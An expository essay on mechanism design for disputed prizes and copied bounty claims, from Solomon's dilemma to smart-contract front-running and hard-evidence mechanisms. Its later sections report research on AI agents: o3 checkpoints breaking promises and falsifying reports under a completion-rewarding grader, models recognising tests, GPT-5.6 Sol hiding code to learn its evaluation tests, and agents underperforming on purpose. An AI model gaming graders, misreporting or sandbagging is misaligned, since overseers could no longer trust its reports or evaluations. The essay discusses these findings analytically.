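*Efficient allocation of a "prize"* (Glazer and Ma, 1989) treats Solomon's dilemma as the problem of giving a prize for free to the claimant who values it most. *Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms* (Pauly, 2018) sets out a simple two-stage version for a disputed painting.

Suppose the painting is worth 100 to its owner and 60 to the rival. A moves first and either claims the painting or declines it. If A declines, B gets it free. If A claims, B then claims or declines, and if B declines, A gets the painting free. If both claim, B gets the painting but pays 80, and A pays 1. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

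| | A is the owner | B is the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A declines | 0, 60 | 0, 100 |
| A claims, B declines | 100, 0 | 60, 0 |
| Both claim | −1, −20 | −1, 20 |

If A is the owner and claims, B would lose 20 by claiming too, so B declines. A can therefore claim safely and gets the painting. If B is the owner and A claims, B would gain 20 by claiming too, so it does. A would then end with −1, so it does better to decline at the start, which leaves B with the painting at no charge.

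The price of 80 must lie between the two values. If it were 50, a rival moving second would pay it, and the owner would lose the painting. If it were 110, an owner moving second would not pay it, and the rival would keep the painting. The fine of 1 discourages A from making a claim it expects to lose. Without the fine, a rival moving first would be indifferent between claiming and declining, and if it claimed, B would have to pay 80 for its own painting.

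This mechanism doesn't need stages to get around the monotonicity requirement. If B is the owner, and only then, B would rather pay 80 than let A have the painting, so the preference reversal already involves the right outcome. The stages help by keeping the game short and letting each claimant reason backward from the last move.

Glazer and Ma also have a version for a designer who doesn't know where to set the price. *Distributing Awards Efficiently* (Bag and Sabourian, 2004) describes its rules. B first chooses a fee. If both claimants then insist on the prize, each pays the fee, A bids and pays its bid, and B does the same. The higher bidder wins, and B wins a tie.

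If A is the owner, it can bid 60, and B would gain nothing by matching that bid. B would lose its fee by contesting A's claim, so it doesn't contest. If B is the owner, A would have to bid 100 to stop B, which is more than the painting is worth to A. If A claimed the painting, it would bid nothing and lose its fee, so it doesn't claim. The mechanism relies on the difference between 100 and 60, but the designer doesn't need to know either number.

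Glazer and Ma proved this for two claimants and outlined an extension to more, but Bag and Sabourian found that the extension could give the prize to the wrong claimant. In the extension, every claimant except the first names a fee, the lowest one applies, and the first claimant gets the prize outright if the lowest fee is zero. If two others both name zero, the first claimant wins even if it values the prize least, and neither of the two can change the result alone. Ties between the highest values also cause problems. Bag and Sabourian repaired the mechanism by having the claimants name fees in turn and using the lowest fee above zero. The winner of a contested prize also pays a charge equal to the fee it named.

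### Auctions that nobody enters

Glazer and Ma assume that each claimant knows exactly what the object is worth to the others. Later solutions relax this assumption. Perry and Reny, in *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, assume only common knowledge that the claimant who values the object most knows that it does. In their mechanism, all bidders pay, and the winner may withdraw afterwards.

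Mihara (2011), in *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma*, proposes a simpler auction with a small entry fee. Each claimant says whether it wants to enter. If only one does, it gets the object free. If both do, each pays the fee and they hold a second-price auction. With a fee of 1 and the same values as before, the reasoning goes like this:

- In the auction, neither claimant can do better than to bid what the object is worth to it.
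- The owner knows that it has the higher value, so it expects to win. Even if the rival enters, the owner gains 100 − 60 − 1 = 39, so it enters.
- The rival can foresee this. It would lose the auction and the fee, so it stays out.

The owner gets the object free and no auction takes place. Neither claimant needs to know the other's exact value, but both must know which of them has the higher value and that the gap is larger than the fee. Mihara predicts play by repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The prediction can depend on the order of elimination, and the argument fails if only the owner rules out its dominated strategies at first.

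Olszewski's 2003 mechanism needs fewer rounds of elimination but exposes the designer to collusion. Each claimant says whether the object is its own or the other's. If only one claims it, that claimant gets it. If both claim it, neither gets it. If both disclaim it, they enter a second-price auction in which each pays a small fee but receives the other's bid from the designer.

The designer expects the owner to claim and the rival to disclaim, which would leave them with 100 and 0. But suppose both disclaim, bid honestly and each pay a fee of 1. Each ends with 99, because the designer refunds what the owner pays for the object and the rival receives the owner's bid of 100. If the rival also pays the owner 2 to go along with this, the owner ends with 101 and the rival with 97, so both do better than if they had played as intended. Mihara's auction resists such bribes as long as claimants can't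 submit negative bids, because the designer never pays anything out.

Mihara's auction fails if the two claimants' values may be closer together than any fee the designer could set. Qin and Yang's 2009 mechanism handles this case by making each claimant's entry fee depend on the rival's bid and on the claimant's guess of that bid. The claimants therefore have to guess each other's bids, which they don't have to do in an ordinary second-price auction.

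### When the rival wants it more

All these solutions find the claimant who values the object most. That suits a designer who wants to give research grants to the most productive applicants, which is one of Bag and Sabourian's examples. In an ownership dispute, it helps only if the owner values the object most. In *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem*, Guha objects to reading the Solomon story this way.

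Suppose the painting is still worth 100 to its owner, but the rival values it at 120 because it has a buyer waiting. At a price of 80, B would claim whether it is the owner or the rival, gaining 20 as the owner and 40 as the rival. A therefore always declines, and an owner who moves first loses the painting.

Changing the price doesn't help. At 110, the rival would pay and the owner would not, so the rival gets the painting no matter who moves first. Above 120, neither would pay, and whoever moves first gets it.

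The auctions fail in the same way. In Mihara's auction, the rival now expects to win and gain 19 after paying the owner's bid of 100 and the fee of 1. The owner stays out to save its fee, and the rival takes the painting for nothing. Knowing the claimants' values more precisely would not help, because the mechanism has correctly identified the claimant with the higher value.

A designer who knew that false claimants always valued paintings more than the owners did could use this difference instead, with a challenge stage and large fines like those for the manuscript. But if owners sometimes value their paintings more than their rivals do and sometimes less, the same pair of values can arise whichever claimant is the owner, so the designer can't tell from the claimants' preferences who owns the painting.

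A cash bounty of 100 is worth the same to both claimants, so with the price at 80, the agent that moves second always gets the money. A price of 102 would distinguish the owner from the copier, because the owner loses 5 if the copier collects. An owner moving second would rather claim and lose 2 than decline and lose 5, while a copier would decline and lose nothing. But the price would have to lie between 100 and 105, and the payer can't observe the owner's loss, which sets the upper limit. The fine in a one-round mechanism had the same problem.

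## Gans and Holden: threatening to take the object from every claimant

Gans and Holden's mechanism takes the bounty from all the claimants if they keep contradicting each other. The threat works because A would rather have the bounty destroyed than let B collect it, while B gains nothing either way. The mechanism doesn't sell the bounty, so the payer has no price to set.

### What the designer has to know

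Gans and Holden limit the mechanism to disputes that meet three conditions:

- The owner is one of the claimants.
- Each claimant knows whether it is the owner.
- The owner and the false claimants have different preferences about who gets the object when they don't get it themselves.

They then make four assumptions about preferences:

- Every claimant prefers an outcome without a fine to the same outcome with one.
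- Every claimant prefers getting the object to not getting it.
- The owner would rather a third party got the object than a false claimant.
- A false claimant who doesn't get the object doesn't care whether it goes to the owner or to a third party.

These assumptions are ordinal because each compares two outcomes for a single claimant. They don't depend on how strong a preference is or on whether one claimant wants the object more than another. So it wouldn't matter if the rival in the painting dispute valued the painting more than the owner did, as long as the owner would rather it went to a museum than to the rival.

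The assumptions fit some disputes better than others. In Solomon's case, Gans and Holden have another family raise the child instead of having it killed. A mother who would give up her child to save its life might still prefer that strangers raise it rather than a woman who has just lied to the king. Their assumption about the false mother is harder to accept. They read her words, "It shall be neither mine nor thine; divide it," as indifference, whereas Guha reads them as malice. Guha has the better case, since the false mother says this just after her rival has offered her the child. Indifference is more plausible in a bot that copies claims for money.

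### Two reports and a second message

For the bounty, the mechanism would run as follows:

1. The payer picks one agent at random to be the proposer. The other is the responder.
2. Both agents report at the same time who did the work.
3. If the reports agree, the agent they name collects the bounty and the game ends.
4. If the reports disagree, each agent pays a fine and the challenge stage begins. The proposer, who now knows that the reports conflict, sends a second report.
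5. If the second report matches the responder's, the agent they name collects the bounty and the responder gets its fine back. If it doesn't, both agents forfeit the bounty.

This is a simple case of the Simultaneous Report (SR) mechanism, a two-stage design that Holden developed with four other economists.

Suppose A did the work and the fine is 1. Both agents have already paid the filing fee, so it can be left out. A values collecting at 100, forfeiture at 0 and B's collecting at −5. B values collecting at 100 and the other two outcomes at 0.

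Take first the case in which A is the proposer. Only two reports are possible, so a disagreement tells A what B reported. If A named itself and B named B, A can give in and end with −6, or repeat its claim and end with −1, so it repeats its claim. If A had named B by mistake and B had named A, A would correct itself, because it would end with 99 rather than −1. The first round therefore gives these results, with A's first:

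| A is the proposer | B names A | B names B |
|---|---|---|
| **A names A** | 100, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **A names B** | 99, 0 | −5, 100 |

A does better by naming itself, whatever B reports. B can work this out and prefers a payoff of 0 to −1, so it also names A.

Now let B be the proposer. If B named itself and A named A, B has paid the fine and can no longer get the bounty, so it ends with −1 whether it gives in or repeats its claim. Giving in would give the bounty to A, and repeating the claim would forfeit it. Since B's payoff is the same, we can't use backward induction to predict its choice. If instead A named B and B named A, B would change its report and take the bounty.

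| B is the proposer | B names A | B names B |
|---|---|---|
| **A names A** | 100, 0 | 100 or −1, −1 |
| **A names B** | −5, 99 | −5, 100 |

When each agent names itself, A gets 100 if B then names A and −1 if B doesn't. Even −1 is better than the −5 A would get by naming B, so A names itself without having to guess what B would do. B then names A, because that gives it 0 rather than −1.

So whichever agent proposes, both tell the truth, A collects the bounty and nobody pays a fine. If B did the work, the same reasoning applies with the names swapped. The mechanism therefore fully implements the ownership rule.

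One step in Gans and Holden's proof is too strong. They describe the truth as a weakly dominant report for a false claimant who proposes, meaning that no other report could do better. But if A wrongly named B, B would get 100 by agreeing and only 99 by telling the truth first. The result still holds because A never names B. For the same reason, it doesn't matter how much B values the bounty. If it were worth 1,000 to B, only the entries in the row where A names B would change.

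One round of reports is enough for these preferences, but the second message lets the agents recover from a lie or a mistake. If B proposes, names itself and then gives in, A still collects the bounty and gets its fine back.

### How small and how large the fine can be

The proof requires the owner to prefer forfeiture and a fine to letting the false claimant collect. The fine must therefore be smaller than the owner's loss if the false claimant collects, which is 5 for the bounty. One round of reports had the same limit on the fine. The proof also requires the false claimant to prefer the owner collecting to forfeiture and a fine. Any fine above zero is enough if the false claimant is otherwise indifferent between forfeiture and the owner collecting.

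Gans and Holden answer that the fine can be arbitrarily small. An owner who minds at all if the false claimant collects will accept some fine to prevent it, so the designer need not know how much the owner minds. A payer who has to set a specific fine must still believe that the owner's loss is larger than the fine, but that doesn't require much confidence when the fine is one cent. But as before, a tiny fine leaves B with almost nothing to lose by lying.

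Malice also sets a lower limit, as it did with one round of reports. If *L* is the owner's loss when the false claimant collects, *K* the pleasure that the false claimant takes in the owner's getting nothing, and *F* the fine, the mechanism needs

*K* < *F* < *L*.

Gans and Holden accept that a small fine may not work against a malicious claimant. They object to large fines because these bring back assumptions about how much the claimants can pay and how much they care.

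*Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem* removes the upper limit on the fine, but only for a rival that doesn't want the object. Each claimant says "mine" or "hers". If only one says "mine", she gets the object. If both say "hers", the designer keeps it, and if both say "mine", the designer keeps it and fines them both. The malicious claimant has no reason to say "mine", because she doesn't want the object and the fine is at least as large as her malice. The owner can work this out, so she can safely say "mine". The designer therefore needs only an upper bound on malice and can set the fine as far above it as it likes; Guha's first version of the mechanism threatens to execute both women.

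A copier does want the bounty. For rivals who have some use for the object, Guha adds a payment to both claimants if both disclaim it by saying "hers". Suppose a separating couple dispute a house worth 100 to the first spouse and 40 to the second, and the second also values keeping it from the first at 20. The arbitrator offers each of them 60 if both disclaim the house and fines each of them 30 if both claim it. If the first spouse claims the house, the second loses 10 by claiming it too and nothing by disclaiming it. If the first disclaims it, claiming it is worth 60 to the second and disclaiming it is worth 80. The second therefore disclaims the house in either case, and the first claims it because the house is worth more to the first than the payment of 60.

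Like the price in the painting dispute, the payment must lie between the two claimants' values, so this version can't work for a cash bounty.

Malice isn't rare among people. Guha cites an experiment by Zizzo and Oswald in which two-thirds of the players paid to destroy other players' money, and one by Abbink and Herrmann in which 10 to 25 percent destroyed another player's money without gaining anything.

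### A claim window for payments

In *A Solomonic Solution to Blockchain Front-Running* (2022), Gans and Holden adapt the mechanism for a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. Instead of paying the first valid claim that the blockchain records, the contract waits:

1. The first recorded claim opens a window of fixed length, during which the contract collects any other claims.
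2. If no other claim arrives, the contract pays the claimant.
3. If there are two claims, the contract picks one claimant at random and offers it the chance to withdraw.
4. If that claimant withdraws, the other collects the bounty. If it refuses, the contract destroys the money or sends it to a third party.

A longer window gives claimants less reason to pay for speed, but it also delays payment.

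With the filing fee of 2 back in the calculation, suppose that A did the work and both agents have claimed. These are the possible results, with A's first:

| | It withdraws | It refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The contract asks A** | −7, 98 | −2, −2 |
| **The contract asks B** | 98, −2 | −2, −2 |

If the contract prompts A, A refuses, since −2 is better than −7. If the contract prompts B, B ends with −2 whatever it does. B therefore loses 2 by claiming and nothing by staying out, so it stays out. A can foresee this when it files, and ends with 98.

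The prediction requires B to reason correctly, and A can lose the bounty if B doesn't. If B claims anyway, the contract asks A half the time, and A's refusal destroys the bounty. The other half of the time it asks B, and A gets the bounty only if B withdraws. If one copier in ten claims despite having nothing to gain, A loses between 5 and 10 on average.

The cost of replying can also deter A from defending its claim. Gans and Holden want a persistent copier to pay a second fee, but A must pay it too if it refuses to withdraw. Suppose refusing costs 6 and an agent that does nothing counts as having withdrawn. A would then end with −8 by refusing and −7 by doing nothing, so it would let B collect. Copying would earn B 48 on average, because the contract would select A to respond half the time.

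The claim window makes it cheaper to act on malice. A rival who wants A to go unpaid can file a copied claim at a cost of 2. The bounty is then lost whichever agent is asked, because both will refuse. If the rival values A going unpaid at 10, it gains 8.

Attacks of this kind are a practical concern. *On Identifying Sound Conditions for Frontrunning Resistance* (Holler, Dübler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 287 professional audits of smart contracts, which reported 393 front-running vulnerabilities. In about 37 percent of these, the attacker would gain no money. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker watches for new candidates in an online vote and keeps them off the ballot by registering a dummy candidate under the same identifier first. The figures cover weaknesses that auditors found, not attacks that took place, so they don't show how many attackers are malicious.

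A payer could discourage malicious claims by requiring a deposit from each claimant and keeping both deposits if two claims arrive. With a deposit of 20, the rival whose malice is worth 10 would end up with −12 if it claimed. Unlike the fine in the two-report mechanism, the deposit can be larger than A's loss of 5, because A files before B has any evidence to copy and so never has to choose between paying a fine and naming B. If a second claim arrives, A loses its deposit whatever it does, and refusing still leaves it with −22 rather than −27. However, A has to find the 20 in advance and loses it whenever a rival claims by mistake.

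### Where the forfeited money goes

The payer must not get the money back. If it did, it could wait for A's claim, file a false one from an anonymous account and refuse to withdraw. A would refuse too, so the payer would recover its 100 and get A's work for the filing fee of 2. An agent that expected this wouldn't do the work. Gans and Holden therefore require the contract to destroy the money or send it to a charity whose account the public can verify.

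Destroying the money is safer, because anyone who benefits from a forfeiture has a reason to cause one. A charity that stood to receive 100 could cause a forfeiture for 2. If the contract destroys the money, the payer loses the 100 whether or not A collects it, so the payer gains nothing from a false claim.

Canidio and Danos (2023), in *Commitment Against Front-Running Attacks*, point out that this threat suits only contracts that can destroy what they would otherwise have paid to users. For example, it could not protect someone trying to recover tokens sent to the wrong address if the program that holds the tokens has no rule for destroying them.

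### When more than one claim is honest

A second agent, D, might finish the same work independently and file its claim within the window. The bounty then has two legitimate claimants, but the contract treats them like an owner and a copier. If the agent asked to withdraw refuses, both end with −2, whereas an ordinary contract would have paid one of them.

Gans and Holden suggest shortening the window so that two honest claims rarely fall within it. Claimants may then have to pay higher fees to get their claims recorded in time, and the payer loses the option of comparing honest claims or splitting the bounty between them. The window is also more likely to open with B's claim and close before the blockchain has recorded A's.

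Canidio and Danos keep honest competition by using a different test. They define an attack by whether the claimant could have sent its claim without seeing someone else's. D could have, and B could not, even though the payer sees two identical answers in either case. Their solution is a commit-reveal protocol:

1. The claimant combines its answer with its own address, runs the result through a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and sends the scrambled output to the contract.
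2. Once the blockchain has recorded this commitment, the claimant sends the answer itself.
3. The contract accepts the answer only if it matches an earlier commitment from the same address.

B sees A's answer too late to commit to it. D committed before A revealed anything, so D can still compete. The protocol doesn't depend on how A feels about B's collecting, because it tests what each agent knew before A revealed its answer. It requires an extra message and a delay, and it works less well when a copier can guess the answer in advance. If only three answers are plausible, B can commit to all of them and reveal whichever one matches A's.

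Canidio and Danos's protocol runs inside an individual contract, whereas Gans and Holden had dismissed encryption partly because they thought it would have to be built into the blockchain itself. The protocol seems the better choice for a bounty whose evidence is hard to guess, since it puts no honest claimant's money at risk. Forfeiture is more useful when the evidence has to be public before anyone can claim.

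### From the theory to Ethereum and other disputes

Gans and Holden wrote and published code for a general version of the claim-window contract on Ethereum, a blockchain widely used for smart contracts. The contract keeps the window open for 60 seconds, which they equate to four blocks (batches of recorded transactions). They tried such contracts on Ethereum but give no data on how front-running bots responded.

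The code offers the chance to withdraw to whoever made the most recently recorded claim. It doesn't choose a claimant at random because a blockchain program can't easily generate random numbers without an outside source. Gans and Holden expect the most recent claimant to be the owner in most cases, since a front-runner pays to have its claim recorded first. B still gains nothing by copying. But if B copies anyway, A usually has to reply, and A's refusal destroys the bounty. A random choice would give B a chance to back down half the time.

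Gans and Holden also leave open whether a contract should advertise the clause. If bots can see it, they can avoid that contract and attack others. Gans and Holden suggest that if bots can't see it, the clause might also protect contracts that lack it, once enough contracts have it. The share would have to be very high when copying is cheap. If a copied claim costs 2 and always wins 100 from an unprotected contract, copying remains profitable on average until 98 percent of contracts have the clause. If competition between bots has raised the cost to 50, copying stops being profitable once half of contracts have it.

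In *Mechanism Design Approaches to Blockchain Consensus* (2022), Gans and Holden apply the idea to forks, in which two versions of a blockchain's ledger compete to become the accepted one. An attacker can create a fork to erase a payment and spend the money again. When the versions differ over a payment, the mechanism picks one node, or participating computer, from each. The node whose version lacks the payment can declare the payment invalid. If it does, both nodes pay a fine from money they deposited in advance, and the other node decides whether the payment stands. An honest node will uphold a genuine payment, so an attacker who challenged one would lose the fine and the payment would still stand.

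The designer of the fork mechanism knows that attackers usually try to remove payments rather than add them, so the mechanism can give the final decision to the node that wants to keep the disputed payment. Nobody has to destroy the payment. With the bounty, the payer has no similar evidence about which claimant is lying. However, the fork mechanism needs at least one of the two nodes to be honest.

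Gans and Holden later extended the approach to impersonated Twitter accounts and disputed domain names. The assumption about the owner is plausible in both cases. A company would probably rather see an account in its name closed than let an impostor run it. Impostors' preferences vary more, and one who wants to embarrass the company may be pleased to see its real account closed too, so a small fine would not deter them.

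Someone who registers a domain name to sell it to its natural owner is closer to the indifferent copier, because a name that nobody can use is worth nothing to a reseller. The Ethereum Name Service, which registers names for Ethereum addresses, already protects its users from such resellers without threatening forfeiture. As Canidio and Danos describe, a user first submits the name and the address that will own it in scrambled form, so nobody else can see which name to take.

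## What to do when the owner and the false claimant want the same things

Forfeiture deters B only because A loses 5 when B collects. An owner that cares only about its own balance loses nothing when B collects. If the copier also cares only about its own balance, no mechanism that relies on the claimants' preferences alone can distinguish the two.

### What a learned agent minds

People tend to resent a thief who profits from their work. A learned agent, meaning an AI agent whose behaviour comes from training, may have no such resentment. Suppose that an agent comes to want exactly what its training rewarded. Its ranking of the outcomes then depends on what that was:

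| What training rewarded | A's ranking if A did the work | A's ranking if B did the work |
|---|---|---|
| A's own balance | A collects; forfeiture and B's collecting tie | The same |
| A's balance minus B's | A collects; forfeiture; B collects | The same |
| A's balance, less a penalty when another agent collects for A's work | A collects; forfeiture; B collects | A collects; forfeiture and B's collecting tie |

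Only the last reward produces a preference reversal. An agent that wants to stay ahead of its rivals would refuse to let a copier collect, but if it were the copier, it would be just as keen to stop the owner, so any fine that deterred the copier would also deter the owner. Competition for later jobs can have the same effect if collecting this bounty improves an agent's chance at the next one. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, notes that future opportunities can set agents against each other even when their current payoffs are separate.

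A developer could train an agent with the penalty in the last row, because in a staged dispute the developer knows who did the work. But the agent might learn only to do whatever it thinks will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. Some copies learned that the grader, the automated process that scores their work, rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Others learned that these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

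Early in training, the model broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

These experiments did not involve rival claimants, and a model with safety training might behave differently. Still, an agent like the late version might refuse to let B collect if it believed its grader punished giving in, but not care whether B collected if it believed the grader counted only money. The payer can't observe that belief, and testing claimants in advance may not reveal it, because models sometimes recognise a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences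 as a test and sided with the users.

### Refusing by default

Suppose A loses nothing when B collects. When the contract prompts an agent to withdraw in the claim window, that agent has already paid its fee of 2. A ends with −2 whether it withdraws or refuses, so backward induction can't predict its choice. The contract prompts A half the time, so if A withdraws with probability *p*, copying earns B 50*p* − 2 on average. Copying is profitable when *p* is above 4 percent. If replying costs anything and silence counts as withdrawal, A will always stay silent.

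Gans and Holden have two replies. One is to assume that an indifferent owner refuses to withdraw. A payer can make this more likely by counting silence as a refusal. The other is to let claimants submit their answer with the original claim. An owner that does this should submit a refusal, because a copier that expects one has nothing to gain. They conclude that the owner's loss then no longer matters.

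But B can attach a refusal too. If A has already filed, this doesn't help B, because two refusals destroy the bounty and B loses its fee. B could not have filed first because it had no evidence to copy, so only the agent that did the work can move first. The impossibility proof assumed that the agents have the same moves in both states, which isn't true here.

The reply fails when a false claimant doesn't have to wait. Suppose A has already published its result, so that either agent can file at any time, and both attach refusals. The table gives A's result first:

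| | B claims | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims** | −2, −2 | 98, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, 98 | 0, 0 |

Each agent wants to claim if the other stays out, and to stay out if the other claims. If B files first, A does best to let B collect. If they decide at the same time, there are two equilibria in which one agent claims and the other stays out, and nothing in the table favours the owner. In a third equilibrium, each claims with probability 98 percent and the payer destroys the bounty about 96 percent of the time.

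B might also commit itself before A does any work. If A knows that B's program copies every claim and always refuses to withdraw, A expects to end with −2 if it files, so it has no reason to do the work. B earns nothing from this directly, but it could ask A for money to switch the program off.

### Evidence that only the owner can produce

A more direct way to make the agents' moves depend on the state is to ask for proof. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, study agents that may have hard evidence, meaning evidence that exists only if what it proves is true. Write *E<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*) for everything that agent *i* can prove in state *θ*. A social choice function *f* satisfies their condition, measurability, if

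*f*(*θ*) ≠ *f*(*θ′*) implies *E<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*) ≠ *E<sub>i</sub>*(*θ′*) for some agent *i*.

Whenever the right outcome differs between two states, at least one agent must be able to prove something in one state that it can't prove in the other. If preferences don't depend on the state, no mechanism can fully implement a rule that fails this condition. If the designer can impose large enough fines, the condition is also sufficient, even with only two agents.

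For the bounty, suppose that A keeps a private log of its failed attempts. A can produce the log if it did the work. If B did the work, neither agent can prove anything. Ben-Porath and Lipman adapt Moore and Repullo's three-move game:

1. A names the agent that did the work.
2. B accepts or challenges. The payer gives the bounty to the agent that A named in either case, but a challenge leads to fines.
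3. After a challenge, A may produce the log. A pays 120 if it does and 121 if it doesn't. If the log, or its absence, shows that A named the wrong agent, B receives 120. Otherwise B pays 120.

Leaving out the filing fee, the results are as follows, with A's first:

| | A did the work | B did the work |
|---|---|---|
| A names A, B accepts | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| A names A, B challenges | −20, −120 | −21, 120 |
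| A names B, B accepts | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| A names B, B challenges | −120, 220 | −121, −20 |

A always produces the log if it has one, because doing so saves 1. B therefore gains by challenging a lie and loses by challenging the truth. A can foresee this, so it names the right agent in both states. This works whether or not either agent minds the other's success, as long as the fine is larger than anything A could gain by lying. For a cash bounty, the payer knows how much A could gain.

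If B challenges a true claim by mistake, A has to pay 120 even though it can prove its case. This protects the mechanism against forgery, though it looks unfair. If a log saved A the whole fine, A would spend up to 120 on faking one. Because a fake saves only 1, A won't bother if forging costs more than that. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that their results hold for any positive cost of forgery, provided that the reward for producing evidence is smaller than that cost. A language model might write a plausible log for a few cents, so the reward would have to be below that. A scrambled copy of A's answer, recorded before A reveals the answer as in a commit-reveal protocol, is better evidence because B can't backdate one.

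With three or more agents, Ben-Porath and Lipman can use a single round and make the fines as small as they like, but they need a rule like Maskin's, in which agents who disagree compete to name the largest number. They also have a version without fines for dividing goods, which requires that every agent receive something the designer can take away. The ownership rule doesn't meet this condition because it gives a false claimant nothing. A payer could meet it by promising each claimant a small sum, though this would attract more false claims.

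Evidence can help even when a copier is able to fake it, so long as faking it costs more than producing the real thing. Suppose the payer offers B a choice between 100 with all the intermediate results of the work and 80 without them. If B did the work, it already has the results and prefers the 100. If B copied, it would have to spend 30 reconstructing them, which would leave it with 70, so it prefers the 80. The difference in cost creates a preference reversal between claimants who want the same thing.

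Kartik and Tercieux generalize this to a condition called evidence-monotonicity, which treats the outcome and the evidence as a package. The designer must be able to pair the right outcome in each state with evidence that the agents can provide there without any loss to themselves, so that the rule for choosing packages is Maskin monotonic. A one-round mechanism can work only if this condition holds. With at least three agents, the condition is also sufficient if, whatever the outcome, at least two of them would prefer a different one. Three claimants who each want the bounty meet that requirement, but two don't, because only one of them is disappointed when the other collects.

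### A small preference for honesty

Lying can in itself make an agent worse off if it prefers to tell the truth. *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) requires only a very weak preference of this kind. An agent has it if it would rather send the true message when its choice of message makes no difference to how well it does.

Their mechanism has one round. A and B both report who did the work, and the payer follows A's report. If the reports disagree, A pays a fine of 120 and B pays nothing. Suppose that A did the work and that telling the truth is worth 1 to B. The results, with A's first, are:

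| | B names A | B names B |
|---|---|---|
| **A names A** | 100, 1 | −20, 0 |
| **A names B** | −120, 101 | 0, 100 |

B's report can't affect who collects or what B pays, so B does better by naming A, whatever A does. A can work this out, so it names itself. If B had done the work, B would name itself, and A would end with −20 if it contradicted B and 0 if it agreed. Both agents therefore tell the truth, whichever of them did the work.

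Kartik and colleagues prove that this works for any social choice function with two or more agents, under a condition they call separable punishment. The designer must be able to make one agent worse off than under the right outcome without making the other, honest agent better or worse off. A fine on A that doesn't go to B meets the condition if B doesn't care about A's losses. The agents also need little reasoning to reach the predicted outcome, because B has a best report whatever A does, and A only has to realise this.

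However, the result depends on the direction of a tiny preference. Suppose sticking to its original claim is worth 1 to B. B then names itself regardless of who did the work. If A is the owner, it ends with −20 by telling the truth and 0 by naming B, so it names B, and the copier collects the whole bounty. A copier that enjoys seeing A pay the fine would cause the same failure.

A learned agent that has just filed a false claim might well repeat it. B faces an easier test of honesty than the one Højmark and colleagues gave o3, because B gains nothing by lying, whereas lying helped o3 complete its task. But since B has nothing else at stake, even a weak belief that its grader rewards persistence could decide what it reports. The payer could let B's report determine the outcome and fine B instead, but the payer would then depend on A's honesty.

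### A trap for a careless liar

Glazer and Rubinstein look for a difference in how the honest party and the cheat arrive at their statements. The honest party reports what it saw, while the cheat has to find a lie that would win the prize. Suppose A and B make conflicting statements, and the designer knows how a cheat searches for a lie. Glazer and Rubinstein's rule is to believe A if B could have invented its own statement as a lie when A's was true, but A could not have invented its own statement as a lie when B's was true.

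Their smallest example can be turned into a bounty dispute. Suppose the successful job ran in one of four numbered slots on a shared computer, and both agents saw which. The payer knows that the computer reserves slots 1 and 2 for A and slots 3 and 4 for B, but the agents don't. The payer gives each agent a list of pairs and tells it that it deserves the bounty if the slot appears in at least two of them:

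| | Pairs on the list | Slots that appear twice |
|---|---|---|
| A's list | 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 | 1 and 2 |
| B's list | 1–4, 2–3, 3–4 | 3 and 4 |

Suppose the job ran in slot 3, so B did the work. B finds 3 twice on its list and reports it. A finds 3 only once, paired with 1, so it checks 1 next, finds it twice, and reports 1. The payer must choose between 1 and 3. If the job had run in slot 1, the same kind of search would have led B to report 4, not 3. If it ran in slot 3, A would report 1, which it did. The payer therefore believes B. The same reasoning identifies the owner for each of the other slots.

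The trap works only if A stops at the first lie that fits. If A reported 2 instead of 1, the payer would reason that a job in slot 2 would have led B to report 3, and would wrongly award the bounty to A. A can find this lie without seeing B's list. Only 1 and 2 satisfy A's own list, and the search would produce 1, so once A knows the trick, it reports 2.

Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that a party who understood the method could do better by departing from the expected search, and Rubinstein adds that they don't claim any applications. A strong model would probably understand the method. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests used to judge its work. A model that goes this far to learn how it will be scored is unlikely to settle for the first lie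 that fits a list. An agent that played repeatedly could also find a better lie by trial and error.

Another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples relies less on careless reasoning. Two invigilators hear someone whisper to a student during an exam. One is hostile to the student and reports hearing an answer, "α = 3". The other likes the student and reports hearing only advice to start with the equation α + 1 = 4, which appears on the exam. Neither invigilator has seen the questions. An invigilator who heard the equation could easily solve it and pretend to have heard the answer, but one who heard only the answer could hardly have guessed the equation. The friendly invigilator is therefore probably telling the truth.

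A payer could create a similar gap by hiding one of 1,000 code words in the raw data for the job and withdrawing the data when the first claim arrives. The owner would have seen the word, but a copier that had seen only the finished result would have to guess. A guess is worth 0.10 on average, so a fine of 1 for a wrong answer would deter guessing, however well the copier reasons. The word is evidence that only the owner can produce, unless the copier opened the data before the payer withdrew it.

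### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

Ben-Porath and Lipman illustrate hard evidence with a pianist, who can prove she can play by playing, or hide it by hitting random keys. Someone who can't play can only hit random keys, which proves nothing, because a pianist could do the same. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build this asymmetry into a theory of AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. An agent can pass for a weaker one by underperforming on an evaluation, but it can't pass for a stronger one.

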